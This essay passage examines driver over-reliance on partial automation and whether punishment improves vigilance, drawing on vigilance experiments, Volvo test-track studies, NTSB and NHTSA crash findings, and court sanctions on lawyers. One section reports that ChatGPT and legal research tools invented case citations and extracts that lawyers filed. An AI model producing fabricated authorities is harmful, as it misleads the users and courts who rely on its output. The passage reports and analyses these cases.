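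Some of the artificiality comes from the need to measure sensitivity. Researchers need false alarms to calculate it, so they have designed tasks that produce more of them or asked people to rate their confidence after every event. Jerison complained in 1977 that raising the false-alarm rate might remove the features that make the clock test useful for studying sustained attention. But this research began because trained crews were missing real submarines, so the decline cannot be only a product of the laboratory.

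The complacency experiment was also unrealistic because its automation missed between 12 and 42 faults an hour, and no carmaker could sell a system that failed that often. Failures in a car are much rarer, which probably makes them harder for a driver to catch, since people tend to miss a larger share of rare signals. But nobody in the simulator could be hurt or prosecuted for missing a fault. Experiments on accountability bear on whether such consequences would have made people look more often.

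People also detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. Each of Mackworth's double jumps was over almost at once, while the driver who hit a trailer in Switzerland had about 18 seconds to notice that the lane was closed. An observer who misses a flicker of a pointer might easily notice a closed lane in that time, so the clock test is weak evidence that the driver could not have seen it. The test also cannot rule out a long lapse in which he was facing the road but thinking about something else.

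### One person in court

Suppose a driver hits a stopped truck after an hour of supervising an assistance system, and an expert testifies about the vigilance decrement. In the three curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, observers missed about 15 to 33 percent of signals at the start and about 25 to just under 50 percent by the end. The increase accounts for only about 30 to 40 percent of the late misses, and the observers would presumably have missed the rest anyway. The expert could say from these figures that the hour of watching made a miss more likely, but not that it probably caused the driver to miss the truck.

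A court would also have to decide what the particular driver was doing, which an average result cannot show. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test during several nights without sleep, and his score never fell. He later explained that he had not really been watching. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes how he paced the room counting the clicks and pressed the key when his count showed that the pointer had gone one space too far. The test allowed 15 seconds to respond, so this usually worked. Shackel's performance did not decline as other people's did, but his score did not prove that he was paying steady attention.

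Expert evidence could still correct some mistaken inferences, such as that anyone who misses a visible signal must have been doing something else or must not have cared. Mackworth's observers missed signals even though they had nothing else to do. The evidence would help most where the driver had no phone in hand, the hazard was brief or faint, and the car's records showed a long period without any need to intervene. None of the convicted drivers discussed earlier clearly fits that description.

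The experiments are more useful for judging a design. A maker sells the same system to thousands of people, so their average behavior matters even though nobody can predict which of them will miss a failure. Cummings could not show that McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. But if people with other things to do tend to stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, a maker can expect some of its customers to stop checking too, and can consider the consequences before selling the car.

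## Studies of drivers and investigations of crashes

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments that researchers at Volvo Cars ran with 106 drivers. The experiments were much closer to driving than the 1992 gauge experiment. In two of them, 76 people supervised a car that drove reliably for half an hour and then headed straight for an object in its lane. Twenty-one of these drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

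### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reexamined the recordings of those 76 drivers to see when each reacted. The test car was a Volvo XC90 on a track built like a rural road, and a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The test car followed another Volvo at up to 70 kilometers per hour. After 30 minutes the two cars went through a curve and over a crest, and the driver could see an inflatable car or a garbage bag in the lane, 206 meters and about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about three seconds from the object. The test car didn't brake or give a warning.

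The researchers had told the drivers that this could happen. Sixty of them had classroom training and the other 16 had written instructions, which covered the system's limits and the driver's duty to step in. Drivers who looked away from the road for too long, or too often, got a reminder. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

None of the 21 drivers who crashed had braked, and about half had not steered either. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

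Afterward, all the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Both groups typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 15 meters at that speed. Almost all who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

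In the gauge experiment, people apparently missed faults because they were busy with other tasks. Most drivers on the test track seem to have noticed that something was wrong and waited for the car to deal with it.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, which weakens the ratings as evidence. Someone who has just sat still while a car hit something may well conclude that they trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. All 76 drivers were supervising, so the figures also don't measure how many would have hit the object while steering themselves. Of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car, 8 hit it, about the same proportion as for the garbage bag, so a sensible decision to let the car run over a bag cannot explain much of the crashing.

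An earlier analysis of the same drives found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour. Just before the object first came into view, the drivers who crashed were looking at the road about 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the others. Paying more attention earlier in the drive might have prevented some of the crashes, even though nearly all the drivers were looking at the road by the end.

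### Watching the road and being ready to act

Courts tend to treat these as the same thing. The Swiss judge reasoned that nobody paying even the slightest attention could have driven into a large obstacle on a clear day without braking. On the test track, people did roughly that while looking straight at the obstacle. The Swiss driver also said a vehicle ahead had moved out of the lane at the last moment, which is the situation the Volvo researchers staged.

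The judge may still have been right about this driver, since the signs gave him much more warning and another driver contradicted his story. But a court cannot safely infer from a driver's failure to brake that the driver was not looking. Even among the 55 people who avoided the object on the test track, only 6 braked, and the rest steered around it.

A driver who watches the road but waits for the car to act may still be at fault. The researchers had specifically said that the driver would have to deal with objects in the lane, and 25 of the high-trust drivers steered in time. A court could reasonably say that a careful driver would not wait to find out whether the car had detected a stationary vehicle. The driver's fault would then be a mistaken belief about the car, which a rule requiring drivers to keep their eyes on the road would not correct.

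The maker also has a part in a driver's mistaken belief, since makers influence what drivers expect. The drivers in this experiment had better instruction than most car buyers get, yet half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed it for many of them. Victor and colleagues concluded that a system should either not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part. They all worked for Volvo, so they were not writing as critics of the industry.

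### Weeks and years of use

Real owners drive much longer than half an hour without a failure. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) quotes Guy Mangiamele, whose firm AMCI Testing evaluates new car technology, as saying that it might take 500 or 1,000 miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but "at some point it's going to get something wrong." At 60 miles per hour, 1,000 miles is almost 17 hours of driving.

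Researchers know less about how using partial automation over long periods changes drivers' behavior. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes changes within ten-minute drives by university students and staff in a simulator, and notes that these changes might take longer to appear in a real car. In *Sichere Nutzung assistierter Fahrfunktionen (Level 2)* (2025), the German Road Safety Council (DVR) called for publicly funded research on how drivers' behavior changes over long periods and which ways of keeping them involved work best. One of the two field studies it cited followed drivers for four weeks, which is long enough for the novelty to wear off but short compared with the years people own a car.

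The council thought that confusion about which mode the car is in, or poor awareness of the traffic, might make assisted driving more dangerous than ordinary driving, but that nobody could yet quantify the effect. It was less worried about hands-free systems. Studies of American hands-free systems do not suggest that they are riskier than systems that require hands on the wheel, which is consistent with the Volvo result.

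Volunteers in driving studies know they are being recorded, and people who agree to a month of cameras in their car may be more careful than average. These studies may therefore make drivers look more careful than ordinary owners are. Crash investigations have the opposite bias because they cover only drives that ended in a crash.

### What crash investigators concluded

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable causes as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation." The board added that Autopilot's design contributed to the over-reliance by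 letting the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods.

In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. His family later settled with Tesla. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists the system's limitations first in its statement of the cause, followed by the driver's distraction and over-reliance. It also attributes his complacency partly to Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring. An earlier crash had wrecked the cushion meant to soften impacts with the barrier, and the state had not repaired it.

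The NTSB has since reached similar conclusions about other crashes, including two in which Fords using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Its report on those two, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), shows that the problem is not limited to Tesla.

| Crash | The driver's part | The design's part | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
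| Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | Inattention from over-reliance | Allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's own guidance | Truck driver failed to yield |
| Mountain View, 2018 (Tesla) | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and over-reliance | Steered out of the lane; monitored the driver ineffectively | State agencies left a damaged safety cushion in place |
| Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | Inattention from over-reliance | Allowed disengagement; Tesla had not limited use to suitable conditions | Truck driver failed to yield |
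| San Antonio, 2024 (Ford) | Distraction, probably by the navigation system, from over-reliance | Driver monitoring did too little about distraction | None listed |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford) | Alcohol, distraction, over-reliance and speeding | Same monitoring; allowed excessive speed in a work zone | None listed |

The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, shows most clearly how a crash investigation differs from a criminal case. The NTSB found that the driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone and was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. A prosecutor could prove a serious offense from those facts without mentioning BlueCruise. The NTSB also asked why the car had let a driver go that fast in a work zone with BlueCruise on, and it recommended that Ford change the system to reduce speeding.

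The contrast does not prove that the courts are wrong. The board's job is to prevent the next crash, so it can list everyone who might have done something differently, including people nobody has accused of anything. People go wrong when they treat a conviction as an equally full explanation. If the driver at Williston had survived and gone to prison, other drivers could still have used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. Almost three years after that crash, at Delray Beach, another Tesla drove under another truck that was crossing its path.

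The board's findings also have weaknesses. At Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, the Tesla drivers died, so nobody could ask what they had expected the car to do. Investigators inferred over-reliance from how long the drivers had done nothing and from the cars' records. But people in ordinary cars also play with their phones and fail to see trucks. Investigators can more easily infer over-reliance once they know that the car was steering and the driver did not react.

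### The regulator's 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, examined many more crashes in less depth. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators set aside about half, including 165 that were another vehicle's fault and 131 in which they could not tell what had happened. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the Tesla lost traction on a wet or otherwise slippery road.

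In the remaining 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes closely and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. Those drivers were relying on a function that was no longer on. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, made a similar mistake in 2026 after years of using Full Self-Driving. Carscoops reported that he wrongly assumed the system was on and bent down for his phone, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke several bones and took full responsibility. But a car's design can make it easier or harder to tell whether the car is steering itself, and a driver's mistake about this is not simply a case of trusting the system's abilities too much.

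The frontal crashes are the best evidence about what drivers could have done. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

If these crashes are typical, drivers rarely have no chance to avoid a crash. The clearest candidates for Elish's moral crumple zone could appear only in the bottom row. More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds, enough to brake hard or change lanes if they recognized the danger.

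But drivers may not recognize a hazard as soon as it is visible. Investigators who know that a car hit a parked truck can find the moment the truck appeared in the video. To the driver, it may have been a distant vehicle that might have been moving. On the test track, the object came into view at 11 seconds, yet most drivers took several seconds to show surprise, and many of those who avoided it steered only in the last two seconds.

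NHTSA also checked what drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not engaged enough in driving. That is probably true of many of them, but the people who crashed on the test track were looking directly at the object, and their pedal and steering records would have been much the same. Without video of the driver's eyes, investigators cannot tell from a log whether the driver was reading a text message or waiting for the car to brake.

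The drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for being engaged, so a driver who assumed that no warning meant they were doing enough would have been wrong. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that did a great deal. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its own steering, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" made things worse because it suggested that the driver was not in control.

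In December 2023, Tesla issued a recall to improve the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. It acknowledged in its filing that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes." The agency immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

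To describe drivers' behavior as "foreseeable misuse" is to say that they misused the system and that its maker is still accountable. The Miami plaintiffs argued much the same to their jury. A recall does not determine who owes damages, but this one covered about two million cars, whereas a conviction applies to a single driver.

### Supervised self-driving

The agency's later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating how the system performs when fog, glare or other conditions reduce visibility. It has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, asks Tesla for more information on whether the system fails to detect such conditions and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond." In October 2025,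 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations, mostly at intersections.

Whether the system alerts the driver matters for fault. If the system does not detect that its cameras' view is impaired, it will keep driving as before, and the driver has to notice the problem from the road alone. Drivers can generally see fog or low sun, but they cannot tell how much of it the car's cameras can tolerate.

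In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), used federal filings to identify three more fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Redactions in the records limit what the public can learn about these crashes. Such reports are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence that the system caused a crash. NHTSA set aside roughly half of the 956 crashes it reviewed, and in the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, the driver had engaged the system but was pressing the accelerator to the floor.

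### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

None of these investigations shows whether assistance systems cause more crashes than they prevent, because crash files don't record the trips on which the system or the driver avoided a crash. To find out, researchers need to know how many miles people drive with the system on and off, on which roads, and how many crashes occur in each case.

Tesla has some of this information, but NHTSA found large gaps in it. A car reports a crash only if it has a cellular connection and the antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Most of the rival makers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparing the number of reports alone is not fair. But NHTSA found that Tesla's data collection did not fully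 explain why its crash reports differed from those of its rivals. NHTSA also looked at the circumstances of the crashes.

Insurers have better records of crashes but do not know whether the system was on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that insurers fund, compared cars that had partial automation with similar cars that did not. Its sister organization had already found from insurance claims that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but that adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further benefit. For BMWs, the emergency and cruise-control features brought large reductions in claims, but partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

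Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Front-to-rear crashes were 54 percent less common in Rogues with collision warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control than in Rogues with none of these features. They were 62 percent less common in Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a further drop of about a sixth. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system and its lane centering often does not work. The difference was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that the result was probably explained by something other than the automation, such as the headlights or the kind of person who buys the better-equipped car. For BMWs, the study found no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane.

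The slow-road comparison is a good reason to distrust the 62 percent, but it does not show that partial automation has no effect. If, to use invented numbers, a tenth of crashes would happen with the system on even if it had no effect, then halving those crashes would cut the total by 5 percent, and raising them by half would increase it by 5 percent. Differences in headlights could easily hide either change. Cicchino reduced this problem by looking at highways separately, but still had no record of when the system was on. The cars were also five to 11 years old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

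Crash rates also depend on who uses the systems. Carscoops reported that Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night, said her car had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. If many drivers with poor eyesight rely on such cars, a raw crash rate could make the technology look dangerous even if it helped them. The technology could also encourage them to make trips they would otherwise have avoided.

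IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The German council also classes it as a comfort function, though the council thinks the newer systems could improve safety if people use them properly. This weakens the Chamber of Commerce's argument in the Miami appeal that an "innovation tax" will lead to more deaths. Automatic emergency braking clearly reduces crashes, but there is little evidence so far that the automatic steering McGee was relying on does, and carmakers can sell the braking without the steering.

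## Whether the threat of punishment makes people more watchful

Strict rulings can prevent crashes only if the threat of punishment changes how people behave. Researchers cannot threaten drivers with prison to test this, so the evidence comes from experiments in which people were accountable to the experimenter or could lose small sums of money, and from cases in which courts punished lawyers for trusting AI.

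### Answering for one's errors

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not expect to answer for anything. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors.

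People who used the aid had a lot of room to improve. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes another experiment with this kind of task, in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick, reported their position at points on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them had the aid, which failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew the gauges were always right. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, responding correctly to about 89 events instead of 84.

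These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They seem to have been saving effort, which accountability could plausibly change.

Courts hold drivers responsible for the whole drive, so the law resembles the forms of accountability that worked in experiments. But an experimenter records every error, while a driver who looks away usually goes unpunished.

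Professional pilots responded differently from the volunteers. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterward, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The lack of an effect makes sense if pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. It also suggests that the threat of punishment may do little to make drivers more watchful, because they already have a strong reason to avoid a crash.

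The results of newer experiments with decision aids also conflict. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

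In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. Only the warning about errors made people check the recommendations more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports that such warnings reduce the biases people pick up from an AI system. Being told that you are responsible is much milder than being prosecuted. Still, the result suggests that a ruling could help by publicizing how a system fails, whereas the rulings against drivers mostly publicized who was responsible.

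Penalties may not help at all when people have no good way to check the advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then see an AI system's opinion and decide again. Half of the AI opinions were wrong. Everyone earned 50 cents for a correct answer, and in some rounds they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. In two of the three groups, people facing a loss were 6 to 8 percent less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Pressure was not a significant predictor of reliance in the researchers' statistical models, so the threat may have made no real difference, but it did not produce the improvement they expected.

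People working alone get only about 55 percent of these reviews right, which is barely better than guessing, so they can't tell when to overrule the machine, however much money is at stake. The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, had accurate gauges in front of them and only needed a reason to look at them.

Real work might give people a reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. It was more common among paid online volunteers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check explains much of the bias in earlier experiments. But experts also know more than volunteers do, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

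According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment due to finish in December 2027, varies people's trust in a forecasting tool separately from their accountability for its errors. The results should help show how much accountability matters by itself.

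### Paying people to stay alert

A driver on an empty highway has no advice to check and must keep watching for something that may never happen. Psychologists have tested whether money slows the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, in that kind of task.

In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016), people watched pictures that changed every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key for each city and hold back for the one picture in ten that showed a mountain. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each mistaken press on a mountain cost 25 cents. People in this version did better than an unpaid group in an earlier study, but their accuracy still declined over ten minutes at about the usual rate.

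In the other version, only one specially marked mountain mattered, and a mistake on it cost the whole $18. People did not know when it would appear. Three groups of 18 who had already done the task once each showed no significant decline. Among people new to the task, one group declined and another did not.

This is the best laboratory evidence for defenders of strict rulings. The large loss makes the experiment resemble driving, where nothing goes wrong for a long time and then one mistake has severe consequences. The result also suggests that the vigilance decrement is not purely a loss of ability. Esterman and colleagues cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance fell over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered an incentive.

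But people in the experiment knew the expensive mountain was coming. Drivers who trust their car think a failure is unlikely, so over-reliance weakens the threat of punishment along with the fear of a crash. The people in the experiment also had to respond to nearly every picture, while a driver supervising a good assistance system has almost nothing to do. And only the $18 was at stake in the experiment, whereas drivers already risk their lives.

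*Not all benefits are equal* (Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg, 2026) compared penalties with rewards in a 35-minute task. Thirty people had to press a key for most letters or numbers and hold back for the rest, and the stakes changed every 20 trials.

| What was at stake | Failures to hold back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| Losing 20 cents for a failure | 21.4% |
| Earning 20 cents for a success | 17.8% |
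| Both | 14.8% |

The penalty reduced failures by about a third. Rewards alone did not work significantly better than penalties alone, but combining the two did. Drivers are not paid for safe trips, though an insurer could offer to pay them.

Colored squares showed people when money was at stake, and they saw the loss immediately after each mistake. They also responded more slowly when they could lose money, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time, which a driver three seconds from an obstacle doesn't have. Even with a penalty, people failed more than a fifth of the time. The researchers did not establish whether incentives slow the decline over a session.

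Other studies suggest that the benefit is real but may not last. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, found that 22 people made fewer errors in a similar task when they might get an electric shock. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved performance only after people's vigilance had fallen. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, reports that rewards help only briefly. In *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor*, people responded faster under an immediate threat but slowed down when punishments came often.

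People can also improve without any threat. Strayer and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, asked 80 students to respond to marks on a screen for about half an hour. Half had a target time, which fell from 450 to 350 milliseconds during the task. The others only had to respond as quickly as possible. Students with a target had fewer lapses, and on several measures their performance declined less over time or not at all. The students could see how fast they had been after each correct response. A legal duty to be in command of the car at all times is more like the vague instruction to respond as quickly as possible, and drivers rarely find out how well they are meeting it.

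Studies of real work have had mixed results. The review cites research on mammogram reading, where a missed cancer can kill the patient, that found no decline in readers' ability to detect signs of cancer. But it also cites studies of automated driving in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. High stakes alone are evidently not enough to keep people watchful. Control over the pace of a task can improve vigilance, and a doctor can usually spend longer on a difficult image.

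### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have punished far more people for over-reliance on AI in legal research than in driving. The best-known case is Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. When the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had also made up.

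In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but under federal rules a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Castel also wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early, so he was punishing them partly for standing by the cases they had cited after they had reason to doubt them.

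The High Court in London considered two such cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. It also said guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

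Neither court prohibited trusting AI. A lawyer may use it for every brief, as long as someone looks up the cases. In 2026 one US state changed its rules to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Lawyers who use specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though the tools retrieve real documents before answering. Looking up a case to confirm that it exists catches only the simplest errors. A lawyer has to read the decision to know whether it supports the argument.

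Some penalties since *Mata* have been much heavier. In May 2025, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 toward the other side's costs. In July, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases. Both cases are prominent, so they do not show how much the typical penalty has increased.

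### What a rising count can show

Manasco's inference is natural, because the number of known cases has grown very quickly. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with material AI made up. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) give earlier counts.

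| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew about tenfold in the year to June 2026, but a running total rises even when new cases become less common. The average number added each day stopped growing after June 2026. Lawyers might have become more careful, or it might only be that courts were quieter over the summer or that Charlotin had less time to add cases.

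More lawyers also use AI than in 2023, and more judges and opponents know to look for invented cases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, that 2 percent contain an invented case and that courts catch a tenth of those. The database would gain 200 cases. If lawyers filed 400,000 such documents the next year, with invented cases in only 1 percent, and courts caught a quarter of those, it would gain 1,000. The count would have risen fivefold even though lawyers had halved their error rate. Courts would still have a bigger problem, with 4,000 bad documents instead of 2,000.

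eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, and asks why nobody has since found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers check the documents in front of them and have little reason to reopen finished cases. Better detection would therefore mostly reveal new cases, so the shortage of old ones is weak evidence against it.

The database also includes people who represent themselves. They can lose a case or pay costs, but they have no license to practice law, so professional discipline cannot deter them. Charlotin notes that the database covers only material that courts have dealt with, not all the invented citations that people file.

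To measure deterrence, researchers would need to take random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicized sanction and check every citation, whether or not a judge had noticed a problem. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker that could reduce the work. They would also need to know how many of the filings involved AI, and to compare courts with severe penalties against similar courts with mild ones. Without that comparison, a fall in invented cases might only mean that the software had improved. Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves, who use many of the same tools but can't lose a law license, would also help.

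Even a clear fall in such mistakes after a sanction would not show that fear had caused it. Schwartz said he had not realized that ChatGPT could make up cases, so lawyers who read about him learned of that risk as well as the risk of punishment. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and later called that hope naive. But the later cases do not show how many lawyers the publicity did reach.

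### Checking a citation and watching a road

A brief contains a limited number of citations, and they stay on the page while the lawyer looks them up. Lawyers know whether they have checked each one, and if they are tired they can usually finish the next morning. Another person or a computer can repeat the check. A court can therefore demand that lawyers verify every case without asking for more than people can do, and the threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to do it.

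A driver has to keep checking the road because a glance that finds nothing wrong is out of date a few seconds later, and the driver cannot go back to a hazard after missing it. People probably notice some of their lapses in attention and miss others. Chidharom and colleagues cite research in which people's reports of mind wandering did not track lapses in their performance, while Strayer and Unsworth cite other work that found considerable overlap between the two. Drivers cannot respond to the threat of punishment by correcting a lapse they have not noticed.

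The difference is one of degree. A lawyer who has looked up 500 genuine citations may skim the next one, and many of a driver's duties involve a single decision, such as whether to pick up a phone. Doctors who use AI readings of medical images fall in between. They can examine an image again, but they may have hundreds to get through and no easy way to look up the right answer.

### When punishment could work

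Punishment is most likely to work when people know they are about to break a rule and can easily avoid doing so. This is true of drinking before a drive, defeating the driver-monitoring system, reaching for a phone, and filing a brief without looking up the cases it cites. Most of the convicted drivers discussed earlier did something like this, but the experiments do not show how many drivers a conviction deters.

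The chance of being punished matters too. Suppose a driver expects the car to fail dangerously once in a million trips and would pay $10,000 after a crash. The expected fine for looking away is one cent a trip. Police can punish phone use without waiting for a crash. If they caught one phone user in a thousand and fined them $200, the expected fine would be 20 cents a trip, although the fine itself is 50 times smaller. People do not calculate like this when they drive, but a penalty that depends on a rare failure is easy to ignore, and easier still as the car improves.

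Punishment is much less likely to help drivers like those on Volvo's test track who looked straight at an object but expected the car to avoid it. A driver who learned from a court case that cars often fail to brake for stationary objects might steer sooner, but drivers could learn the same thing from a carmaker's warning, without anyone going to prison.

If a sober driver's mind drifts after an hour of watching the road, the threat of punishment cannot reliably bring it back. The threat could still lead the driver to act beforehand, either by taking a break, which restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, or by switching the system off on a long, dull road.

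## Experiments on whom people blame

Drivers don't choose to let their minds drift after an hour of watching the road. In an online experiment with 250 participants, researchers in the Netherlands described a driver whose mind had drifted this way to some participants and a driver using the car's entertainment system to others. Both groups put most of the blame on the driver, and the amount was about the same.

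### A driver called Robyn

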